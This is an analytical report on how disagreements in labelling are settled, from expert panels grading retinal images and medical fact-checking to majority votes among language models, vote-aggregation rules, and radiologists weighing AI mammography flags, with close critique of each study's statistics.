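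| Remote panel | Agreement with the in-person panel (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| Severity only, first panel | 0.948 |
| Severity only, second panel | 0.943 |
| Feature checklist, first panel | 0.921 |
| Feature checklist, second panel | 0.963 |

These figures are very high partly because this version of kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of steps between the two grades. On a five-grade scale, a one-step difference counts a sixteenth as much as the largest possible difference, so panels could differ fairly often on neighbouring grades and still score above 0.9. Many of the images were probably also easy. In Schaekermann and colleagues' set of 499 images, the specialists agreed on 329 before any discussion. Measuring agreement on only the disputed images would be a harder test. The study suggests that panels lose little by working remotely, but all five could have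 made the same mistakes.

The panels with the checklist settled their disputes in significantly fewer rounds. The checklist had no consistent effect on the final grades, since one of these panels agreed most with the in-person panel and the other agreed least. A checklist may save time by making the dispute more specific. The specialists have to say whether there are new vessels, which they can check with the filter, instead of arguing over "moderate" or "proliferative". Fewer rounds also give a tired dissenter less reason to give up.

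### What generalists learned from specialists' arguments

A dissenter's reasons for labelling one image differently may also help people label others. Schaekermann and colleagues tested this with ten generalists, eye-care professionals with less retinal training than the specialists. The generalists labelled 36 difficult images, got feedback on their mistakes, and then labelled another 36. Each image in the second set was matched to one in the first that the specialists had disagreed about for the same reason. One group of generalists saw only the specialists' final answers, while the other also read their discussions.

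Reading the discussions helped generalists understand the answers. They strongly agreed that they could explain the correct answer to a colleague in 49.1% of cases, compared with 17.5% for generalists who did not read the discussions. They were also more likely to say they would change how they labelled, but no more likely to agree with the specialists.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The generalists checked each image for four conditions, and the discussions significantly improved accuracy on only one, a blockage of a retinal artery. Accuracy on that condition rose by 10.6 percentage points in the group that read the discussions and 1.7 points in the other. The study found no difference between the groups on the remaining three conditions, including diabetic retinopathy. Four independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant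 result by luck, so the improvement needs to be tested in a larger study.

Generalists who had read the discussions became less confident and rated the new images as more difficult. That may be a good thing, since they had just seen specialists argue over similar cases. But a project that gives more weight to confident raters would then give less weight to the people it had trained.

Some of the comments were about thresholds. One generalist had diagnosed damage from high blood pressure more readily than the specialists and planned to be more conservative. The answer key was the specialists' consensus, so adopting their threshold would count as an improvement even if that threshold was no better than the generalist's own.

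### Medical errors that the first reading missed

With long texts, the main difficulty is noticing an error at all. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Their first-pass annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, marked whether each section of an answer contained a factual error. Of the 1,741 sections that made a claim, the annotators disagreed about 402. They agreed on the other 1,339, marking all but six as free of error.

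Cecil and Freedman then asked the language model GPT-5 to look for errors. They sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with each other or with the model. Medical experts and professional fact checkers reviewed these sections separately. Each adjudicator judged each section first, then read the comments from the annotators and the model before settling on a verdict.

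| Verdict on the 834 sections | Annotators and medical experts | Annotators and fact checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Both found an error | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Neither found an error | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Only the adjudicator found one | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| Only the first-pass annotator found one | 2.6% | 4.8% |

Measured against the adjudicated labels, a first-pass annotator found only about a fifth of the errors. When an annotator did report an error, medical experts' verdicts supported the report 87% of the time and fact checkers' verdicts 75%. An annotator who reports an error that colleagues missed therefore deserves to be taken seriously.

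Treating the first pass as final would also have made the model look useless. Only 2% of the errors it reported counted as real when checked against the labels on which all the annotators agreed, compared with 90% when the labels included the adjudicators' verdicts.

The adjudicators' verdicts aren't a safe final answer either. Two medical experts who judged the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact checkers 33%. The medical experts' 81% agreement is close to what chance would produce. They found errors 89% of the time, and two experts who gave that answer at random equally often would agree on about 80% of sections. This comparison used only 114 pairs of judgments, all on sections that somebody had reason to doubt, where agreement is presumably harder.

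The adjudicators also had reasons to find more errors than the annotators did, since they saw only suspect sections and had comments describing what might be wrong. Some experts who had seen no error at first changed their minds after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have this effect. The comments can't account for all the errors found, because the experts had already reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments. Adjudicators sometimes counted wrong citations or missing information as errors, though the annotators hadn't been instructed to look for either.

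MedExpert is a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. A model flagged sections of these answers that the dataset treated as correct, and medical experts found errors in 78% of the flagged sections they reviewed. Some errors were trivial or outside what MedExpert's annotators had set out to find, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test on the fluid around a fetus.

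### Checking labels that nobody disputed

Most of these procedures start with a disagreement, so they can't correct a mistake that everyone made. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares an algorithm with the graders in a national screening programme. When the two agreed on an image that no specialist had adjudicated, their shared grade became the reference standard. Any mistake they shared would have counted as correct for both.

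Reviewing some undisputed labels as well can catch mistakes on which the graders agreed. In *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, senior graders received every image on which the first two graders disagreed, plus a random 40% of all images. A smaller sample can still reveal a common problem, but it can easily miss a rare one. If 2% of the undisputed labels are wrong, a random check of 100 has about a 13% chance of finding none of them, even if the reviewer never errs.

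## Majorities made of language models

Reviewing labels takes time from doctors, lawyers and other experts, so many projects now have language models do the labelling, and often the checking too. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from Amazon that pairs each of 12,726 product descriptions with a claim about the product, such as that its colour is silver. The label records whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The team used seven models with three differently worded prompts each, for a total of 21 raters. Their 267,246 judgments cost $290.50, or about a tenth of a cent each.

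In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note that models also grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply the rewards used in training and monitor deployed systems. When developers train a model on preferences, they may have several models choose the better of two responses and keep only the examples on which enough of those models agree. An error the models share then becomes part of the next model's training.

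### What a second model adds

Asking one model several times adds almost nothing to asking it once. In a July 2026 study, Li and Hai had 28 models judge each item three times at a setting that makes their output vary. The median correlation between one model's repeated judgments was still 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of the three judgments hardly reduced the losses from errors.

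The correlation averaged about 0.6 between pairs of open-weight models (which anyone can download) from different families. By Li and Hai's formula, an infinitely large panel of such models, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong on about 14% of items. These correlations are between the models' underlying leanings, which show only partly in a yes-or-no answer. Correlations between their errors are lower.

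Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of nine models from seven families were correlated. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Over 1,000 pairs, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 models with independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

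If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and that figure, even with access to the correct answers. But those answers were the majority labels of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items were the ones the annotators disagreed on most. Some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

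More capable models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested ten open-weight judges, which had an effective size of 3.5. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each of these three picked the better response about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gives them an effective size of 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than a single model.

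When a panel like this splits, the dissenter deserves more attention than the models' accuracy suggests. If errors were independent, a lone dissenter among three models of 92% accuracy would be right 8% of the time. The accuracies and correlation that Hossain and colleagues report imply roughly 30%, because when one model is wrong, a second often is too. This estimate is loose because only about 40 of the 400 pairs would have produced a split.

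Adding weaker models to a vote brings in different mistakes but does not always make the majority more accurate. The errors of six frontier models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models. Combining the two groups raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok.

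Choosing models from different developers may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, partly by training simple classifiers on each model's internal activity instead of using its written answer. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

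If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept it is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

When each model's error rate *p* is 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this chance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Improving accuracy can therefore help more than making the models' errors less correlated.

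Language models that don't know an answer may still guess the same one. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

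Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The results, published in October, show how much a majority can miss:

| | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
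| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |
| At least one of 15 people guessing blindly (expected) | 98.7% |

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a project that didn't know which model was best would have done better to use the vote than to pick a model at random. But four models beat the vote, and a project could have found one of them by checking a few hundred answers.

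When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The majority was right on about 257 questions and at least one model was right on 300, so about 43 questions had a correct minority.

Manrique and colleagues write that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised way of combining votes recovers it. The first half of this claim is too strong. With only four options, fifteen people who knew no law and guessed would also include someone with the right answer on nearly every question. The models know far more law than that, but the 98.4% figure doesn't measure their knowledge separately from luck.

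The 98.4% also doesn't help anyone decide which model to believe, because it comes from looking up the correct answer first and then checking whether any model gave it. Someone who doesn't know the answer and sees twelve votes for one option and three for another would need a reason to think that this was one of the 43 questions on which the majority was wrong.

Some of the correct minorities were probably right by luck. On 22 questions, only one to three of the 15 models were right. One of these questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and a single model chose the right option. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The panel also may not have been wrong every time it unanimously contradicted the answer key. All 15 models disagreed with the key on a criminal-law question about when the legal protection of life begins, which Manrique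 and colleagues describe as contested in legal doctrine.

### Vote predictions from models

People's predictions of how others will vote can sometimes reveal a correct minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether this also works with language models, using the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. They compared it with majority voting, choosing the most confident answer, and weighting votes by confidence or by predicted popularity. Five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families each answered every question 25 times, for 125 votes per question. The yes-or-no questions covered common sense, general facts, future events and expert subjects.

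None of the five rules was consistently better than asking a model once. On the questions about future events, every rule did about as well as chance. The surprisingly popular rule also made little difference when applied to each model's own answers. On 100 factual questions, it never differed from the majority vote of that model's answers by much more than two percentage points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right on 28 of 35 questions, or 80%, with an uncertainty range of about 64% to 90%. The test used only the exam's yes-or-no questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. According to one line in the paper's appendix, the surprisingly popular rule produced large gains on this exam, but this contradicts the main text, and the tables don't support it.

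The 80% is also weak evidence for the rule. Individual models were right on only 10% to 28% of these questions, so reversing almost any model's answers would have worked about as well. The exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, and when the questions are yes-or-no, such screening tends to leave ones where models favour the wrong answer. For an ordinary question, nobody knows in advance whether to reverse the answer.

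### A proof that favours majority voting

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare the rules mathematically. They count how often pairs of models give the same answer across many questions, and use those frequencies to predict each model's vote from the others' answers, rather than asking models to predict votes.

The surprisingly popular rule scores each option by its actual votes minus its predicted votes. Ai and colleagues call this score the option's advantage. For majority voting, they define the advantage as the option's actual votes minus an equal share of all votes. They assume that models' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed, that every model does at least as well as guessing, and that the options appear in random order. The right answer's expected advantage is then at least as large with majority voting as with the surprisingly popular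 rule.

Their own inverse rule predicts each vote as if the other models had answered differently. It gives the right answer an expected advantage at least as large as majority voting does. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used a different rule, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer.

Suppose that two of four models are always right on yes-or-no questions and the other two answer at random. When both random models are wrong, the vote is tied 2–2. The two good models always agree, so each one's vote helps predict the other's. The right answer is predicted to get 2.33 votes but gets only 2, so the surprisingly popular rule rejects it. If every model had switched its answer, the prediction would have been 1.67, which is below the actual 2, so the inverse rule accepts it. Across all cases, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time, majority voting 87.5% and the inverse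 rule 100%.

A larger expected advantage doesn't always mean more right answers. When the models are equally accurate and independent, the inverse rule still has a larger expected advantage than majority voting, but Ai and colleagues also prove that no rule is right more often than the majority. In tests on three datasets with four models from 2024, the inverse rule was right 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points more often than the majority. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, it raised accuracy from 17.2% to only 18.7%.

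The inverse rule in effect treats agreement between models as a sign of accuracy, which is a mistake if they agree because they share errors. In the earlier example, the expert is always right and the two generalists make the same mistakes on 20 of 100 items. On each of those items, the expert's answer gets one vote. The inverse rule predicts two votes for it, and so rejects it more firmly than majority voting does. The surprisingly popular rule predicts exactly one vote, which results in a tie.

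### Why the rule can still work with people

People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also expect to be outvoted, so their predictions contain information about that particular question.

The predictions in Ai and colleagues' proof come from averages over a whole dataset, so they can't show that one question is more misleading than another. The proof's assumptions also rule out a misconception that pulls several models towards the same wrong answer, so the surprisingly popular rule has no shared bias to correct and mostly discounts agreement among good models. Ai and colleagues suggest that real models are also less biased than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct, but the high correlations elsewhere make that doubtful as a general explanation.

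Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did ask their models to predict the votes on each question, and the models did this much better than they judged the truth. But the rule also needs some voters who know the right answer and expect to be outvoted. Repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for people with different experiences, and models trained on similar text may all lack the same fact. The proof doesn't explain this experiment, because it assumes independence and the models' errors were strongly correlated.

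The conference version of the experiment, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement among models may be a useful warning that a question needs checking. This would be a poor general rule, because unanimous answers in Kohli's main dataset were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority answers overall.

### When models see each other's votes

Letting models revise their answers can eliminate a correct minority. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu studied groups of small open models that answered multiple-choice questions, learned how their peers had voted and answered again. Groups usually ended up right if most members started right, and wrong if most started wrong. Correct minorities lost 71% to 100% of the time, though only about 5 to 21 questions qualified for this comparison. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models didn't help.

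Hu's basic procedure showed models how many peers had chosen an answer, and sometimes how confident those peers were, but not their reasons. The result resembles that of the experiments in which people saw only each other's answers and a counterintuitive solution failed to spread. It is weaker evidence about debates in which models exchange arguments.

Hu also explains that the damage is hard to undo afterwards because a change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so blocking only the harmful changes would require knowing which first answers were right. Showing models some dissent beforehand was more useful. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often after seeing a unanimous wrong panel as after seeing a divided one.

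### Reading the reasoning instead of counting answers

A model can compare the reasoning behind the answers, much as a human panel can ask a dissenter to explain. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this for mathematics problems. It reads eight attempted solutions and writes a final one, which may combine parts of several. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct.

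Of the three training sets the team tried, the best consisted mostly of problems on which the most common answer was wrong, with some on which it was correct. The team used all the wrong-majority examples and added half as many with a correct majority, and the model scored 50.0% on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. It scored 46.1% when trained only on wrong-majority examples, and 46.7% when trained on every available example, most of which had a correct majority. Majority voting scored 45.9%.

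At least one of the eight attempts was right 61.4% of the time. This is more informative than the 98.4% for Colombian law, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999 and eight random guesses would rarely include the right one. The trained model closed 27% of the gap between majority voting and always choosing a correct attempt when there was one, and between 30% and 57% of it on three other competitions.

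Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the model recovered correct minorities. These percentages don't measure that, because the model can also lose points by rejecting a correct majority and gain them by finding an answer that none of the eight attempts contained. Its largest gains came when the most common answer had few votes.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, report the recovery rate directly. Their method splits each solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, forming a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each branch, an auditing model sees the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the side whose reasoning is better supported. They trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying numbers of supporters, so that it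 couldn't learn to follow the majority.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the audit chose the right answer in 65.35% of cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. A model that solved the problem afresh did so in 34.65%. The audit also kept 97.28% of correct majorities. On harder problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, it recovered 81.82% of correct minorities and kept 91.67% of correct majorities, but these percentages could come from as few as 11 and 12 cases, respectively.

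Whether the audit helps depends on how often the majority is wrong. On GSM8K it overturns about one in 37 correct majorities, so it improves accuracy only if there is more than one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The experiments used small, older models, and with the strongest of them the gain over voting on GSM8K shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little if every solution contains the same mistake.

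### Product labels that an expert overturned

The Amazon dataset shows what a majority of models can miss in ordinary labelling work. Each product already had a label from the program that generated its description. If most of the 21 raters agreed with that label, the team accepted it without human review, as they did for 11,310 products.

An expert then checked a sample of 400 accepted labels and overturned 12 (3.0%). All 12 were among the 300 labels on which the raters had split; the other 100 were unanimous. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimated an error rate of 2.37% among all accepted labels, or about 270 products. The unanimous labels could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, since the expert checked only 100 of them.

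In the other 1,416 cases, the majority contradicted the program's label and an expert decided. The reported error counts imply that the expert sided with the majority in 786 cases (56%), with the program in 470 (33%), and with neither in 160 (11%). Accepting the majority automatically would therefore have improved the dataset overall, correcting 786 errors but replacing 470 correct labels with wrong ones.

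The 21 raters had an effective size of only about 2.6, yet none of them alone did better than the majority. One likely reason for the good results is that the answer was usually in the product description, whereas the models in the Colombian test had to recall the law from memory. Using different models also helped, as three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

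When every model makes the same mistake, their votes don't split, but a contradiction can sometimes reveal the error. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite claims, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the check doesn't require knowing which. Applied to the models' written answers and corrected for their tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't catch the rest because at least one of the two models rejected the opposite, true claim and so didn't contradict itself.

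## Disagreements between experts and models, and who was right

When a model contradicts an expert, someone has to decide which to believe, usually before the truth is known. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) shows how radiologists made this choice in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The readers flagged about 5,500 of these women for consensus meetings, where radiologists decided to recall 1,348 for tests.

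In March 2025 the team published a further analysis of how the meetings treated flags from different sources. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% (86 of 1,886) | 22% (19) |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% (263 of 1,858) | 3.4% (9) |
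| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Women flagged only by the AI were recalled at the meetings about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. But among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the meetings. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, both radiologists had already seen nothing wrong with it, so the radiologists at the meeting probably wouldn't either. It is fairer to compare cases that two of the three readers flagged. The meetings recalled 57.2% of the women when both flags came from radiologists, but only 38.6% when one came from the AI. Among the women recalled, tests found cancer in 2.5% of those flagged by two radiologists and 25% of those flagged by one radiologist and the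 AI. A second radiologist's agreement seems to have added little, perhaps because radiologists find the same harmless shadows suspicious, as the English screening figures also suggest.

This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the meetings gave the AI's dissent too little weight. The cancer rates cover only the women who were recalled, so they don't show whether the meetings should have recalled more of the other 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. The table would be the same if 100 of those women each had a 10% chance of having cancer and the rest had almost none, or if all 1,800 each had a chance of one in 1,000. In the first case, the meetings would have missed about ten cancers while recalling women with a much lower chance on a single radiologist's word. In the second, they would have missed about two cancers and been right to dismiss nearly everyone.

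The trial team acknowledges that the signs in the mammograms the AI flagged may have been less obvious to the radiologists, who may not have mistrusted the AI. The team planned to count the cancers that later appeared among dismissed women to find out what the meetings missed, but it doesn't seem to have published the count yet. Martiniussen and colleagues followed dismissed women in Norway and found that their odds of having cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times those of women whom neither radiologist had flagged.

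The answer matters more now that the AI has taken over one radiologist's job at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Sweden, as Dembrower told Imaging Technology News (2024). With only two readers, the AI's flag is half the evidence the meeting starts with.

### Overruled AI flags, 39 months later

A British study has the follow-up that the Swedish trial still lacks. Warren and colleagues repeated the arbitration for 45,602 London women with 39 months of follow-up, and also ran a version in which Google's AI replaced the second reader.

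Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers early. The study included 371 women whose cancer doctors found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 124 of these women, while the two original human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, screening with the AI recalled 31 of them and screening with two human readers recalled 21.

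The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 13 whose cancer the clinics had found at the original screening, and on 2,307 women who did not have cancer. About 4% of the overruled AI flags were therefore correct, or one for every 25 false alarms. In the human version, the arbitrators dismissed about 41 healthy women for each woman with cancer.

Some of the AI's 93 correct flags didn't point to the tumour. The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, and in 84 of the cases experts had marked where the tumour was or later appeared. In 36 of these, all the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. It marked only the tumour in 24 cases, and the tumour and other areas in 20. In the remaining four, the woman had more than one tumour and the AI marked one of her tumours. If the same proportions hold for all 93, the arbitrators rejected about 53 flags that pointed to a real tumour,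 or one for every 40 or so false alarms they rejected. By that stricter count, the arbitrators don't seem to have treated the AI much worse than they treated human readers, although nobody checked whether the human readers' flags were in the right place.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a related British study, found a similar problem with location. The AI flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those cases but the exact lesion in only 58.1%.

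The arbitrators could also compare a mammogram with an earlier one, which the AI doesn't use. Earlier images were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all the arbitrated cases in the AI version. Checking them is sensible, because a shadow that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, but it may sometimes have led arbitrators to dismiss a slow-growing tumour.

The arbitrators had little information for judging the AI's warnings. The AI calculates a score for each box, but the display leaves the scores out, so a strong warning looks the same as a weak one. It also doesn't show what kind of abnormality a box contains. A human reader can point to a cluster of calcium specks and defend the suspicion, as the radiologist who measured the enlarged heart did. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence and the type of lesion, and reducing the number of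 stray boxes. They also raise the option of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

### Experts who go along with a wrong model

Giving a model's dissent more weight can lead experts to abandon correct views. When an expert who is right 97% of the time works with a model that is right 90% of the time, the expert is right in 97 of their disagreements per 1,000 items and the model in 27. If the expert gives in half the time regardless of who is right, the expert's accuracy falls to 93.5%. Seeing the model's answer helps only if the expert gives in much more often when wrong than when right. If the expert gives in on 20 of the 27 mistakes, accuracy improves only if the expert also gives in on fewer than 20 of the 97 correct answers.

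*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' readings of 758 mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the women had cancer.

| | Cancers flagged (of 379) | False alarms (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 318 | 126 |
| Radiologists with AI | 295 | 57 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

When the radiologists used the AI, they flagged 23 fewer cancers and raised 69 fewer false alarms. Both changes brought them closer to the AI's own results. The AI flagged only 261 cancers, so the radiologists using it must still have flagged at least 34 that it missed. Without it, they had flagged at least 57 such cancers.

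These are net changes, so they don't show how many individual readings changed from right to wrong. Some radiologists may have dropped a correct suspicion while others found a tumour because of the AI, and these changes would partly cancel out. The unusual mix of cases also affected the results. When the same mammograms were originally read in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists flagged 241 of the cancers and raised only 17 false alarms. The study's radiologists were much more suspicious, and the AI may have partly corrected this. It might have a different effect in ordinary screening, where radiologists are already less suspicious.

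A more direct test is to show experts deliberately wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms in 2023. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

One safeguard is to have the expert answer first. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that German radiologists used. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI's score was above a set threshold, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then keep or change the assessment. This records the radiologist's opinion before the AI can influence it, and researchers can later count how often a changed assessment led to a cancer diagnosis. The safety net can make a radiologist reconsider a missed tumour,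 but it doesn't protect a radiologist's correct suspicion when the AI misses the tumour.

In the largest randomised comparison in this report, any harm from experts yielding to AI was not large enough to increase missed cancers overall. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports on a trial of 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with two radiologists and no AI, a difference of about 11 women in each group of 53,000. Radiologists may still have dropped some correct suspicions, if the AI helped them find at least as many other cancers.

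### Using a model's dissent to audit labels

Models and experts also disagree about labels that a project has already accepted. A model can check hundreds of thousands of these labels and flag those that differ from its own, which experts can then review.

*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes such an audit in a Chinese screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Human graders had sorted 736,083 retinal images by whether the disease was serious enough for referral to a specialist. A model disagreed with them on 67,225 images, or about 9%. Two ophthalmologists reviewed random samples of these images without knowing how the graders or the model had classified them. A senior ophthalmologist decided when the two disagreed.

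| Type of disagreement | Images in the dataset | Images reviewed | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders said refer, model said no | 9,339 | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| Model said refer, graders said no | 57,886 | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

If these rates hold for all the disagreements, the model was right in 8,933 of them, which is 13% of the disagreements and 1.2% of all the labels. A project that reviewed only the disputed images the model considered healthy would find a wrong label in nearly two out of three. Reviewers of the other disputed images would have to check about 19 to find each missed case, but a missed case could lead to a patient losing their sight.

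The graders were wrong surprisingly often about images they had marked for referral, even though at least two graders had looked at each of these. A single grader had decided most of the "no" labels. Among images that turned out to show no diabetic eye disease, the most common cause of error was severe short-sightedness, which changes how the retina looks (28.5%). Another 22% looked normal, and specks or other artifacts accounted for 10.8%. When graders missed serious disease, the most common reason was overlooking scars from laser treatment (41.8%).

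Correcting the labels raised the model's estimated sensitivity, the share of serious cases it found, from 79.6% to 92.1%. The new estimate is probably too high, because the ophthalmologists reviewed only images on which the model and the graders disagreed. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the model's answer, and the audit could not find disease that both had missed. The model and the graders had agreed that 632,457 images needed no referral. If only 0.5% of those labels were wrong, the model's true sensitivity would be about 86%.

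The ophthalmologists also had only the same photographs, so their verdicts are informed opinions, unconfirmed by a scan or a later diagnosis, though they did not see the earlier labels. Experts who reviewed language models' dissents upheld 78% of those they checked in the MedExpert dataset and 56% in Amazon's product dataset.

These percentages don't rank the models by accuracy. When a model disagrees with the original labels, it will usually be right if the labels were careless and usually wrong if they were excellent, even if the model is equally good in both cases.

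### Experts who disagree about which labels are wrong

An audit also assumes that experts can recognise a wrong label. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, tested this on 16,577 photographs of skin conditions whose diagnoses came from captions in online atlases. They asked medical crowdworkers whether each diagnosis was "clearly wrong", and told them to answer no if it was unlikely but possible. They then combined the answers using a model of each worker's ability and each image's difficulty, and classed 5,346 diagnoses (32%) as errors.

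Three practising dermatologists then checked 400 of the images under the same instructions. Their agreement on label errors, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. If they had judged about half of the diagnoses to be wrong, two of them would have given the same answer roughly 71% of the time. Their agreement on whether two photographs were near-duplicates was 0.91, so the low figure for label errors wasn't due to general carelessness.

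The dermatologists' majority view matched the crowd's on 67% of the images. Both figures would probably be higher for the whole dataset, because Gröger and colleagues chose the 400 images evenly across the range from almost certainly correct to almost certainly wrong, so the sample contained many doubtful ones. Some of the dermatologists may also have agreed that a diagnosis was unlikely but disagreed about whether it was unlikely enough to call clearly wrong.

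Still, the check is itself a majority vote, and the dataset has no biopsies to show whether an outvoted dermatologist was right.

Automatic methods did badly on these images. Confident Learning, which looks for labels that a trained classifier rates as unlikely, ranked a wrong diagnosis above a correct one 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best method, which Gröger and colleagues had developed earlier, did so 58% of the time. Of the 100 diagnoses that each method ranked as most suspicious, at most 35% were errors by the dataset's standard, compared with about 32% expected in a random selection. Either the methods can't recognise wrong skin diagnoses, or the standard is too unreliable to show when they do. Gröger and colleagues report that the dermatologists' disagreements don't change which method performs best, but that doesn't show how good the best method is.

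### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians can settle a disagreement without asking a more senior panel, because a proof shows who was right. A recent example concerns how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which here are tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about *n*<sup>2.81</sup> operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers.

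By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

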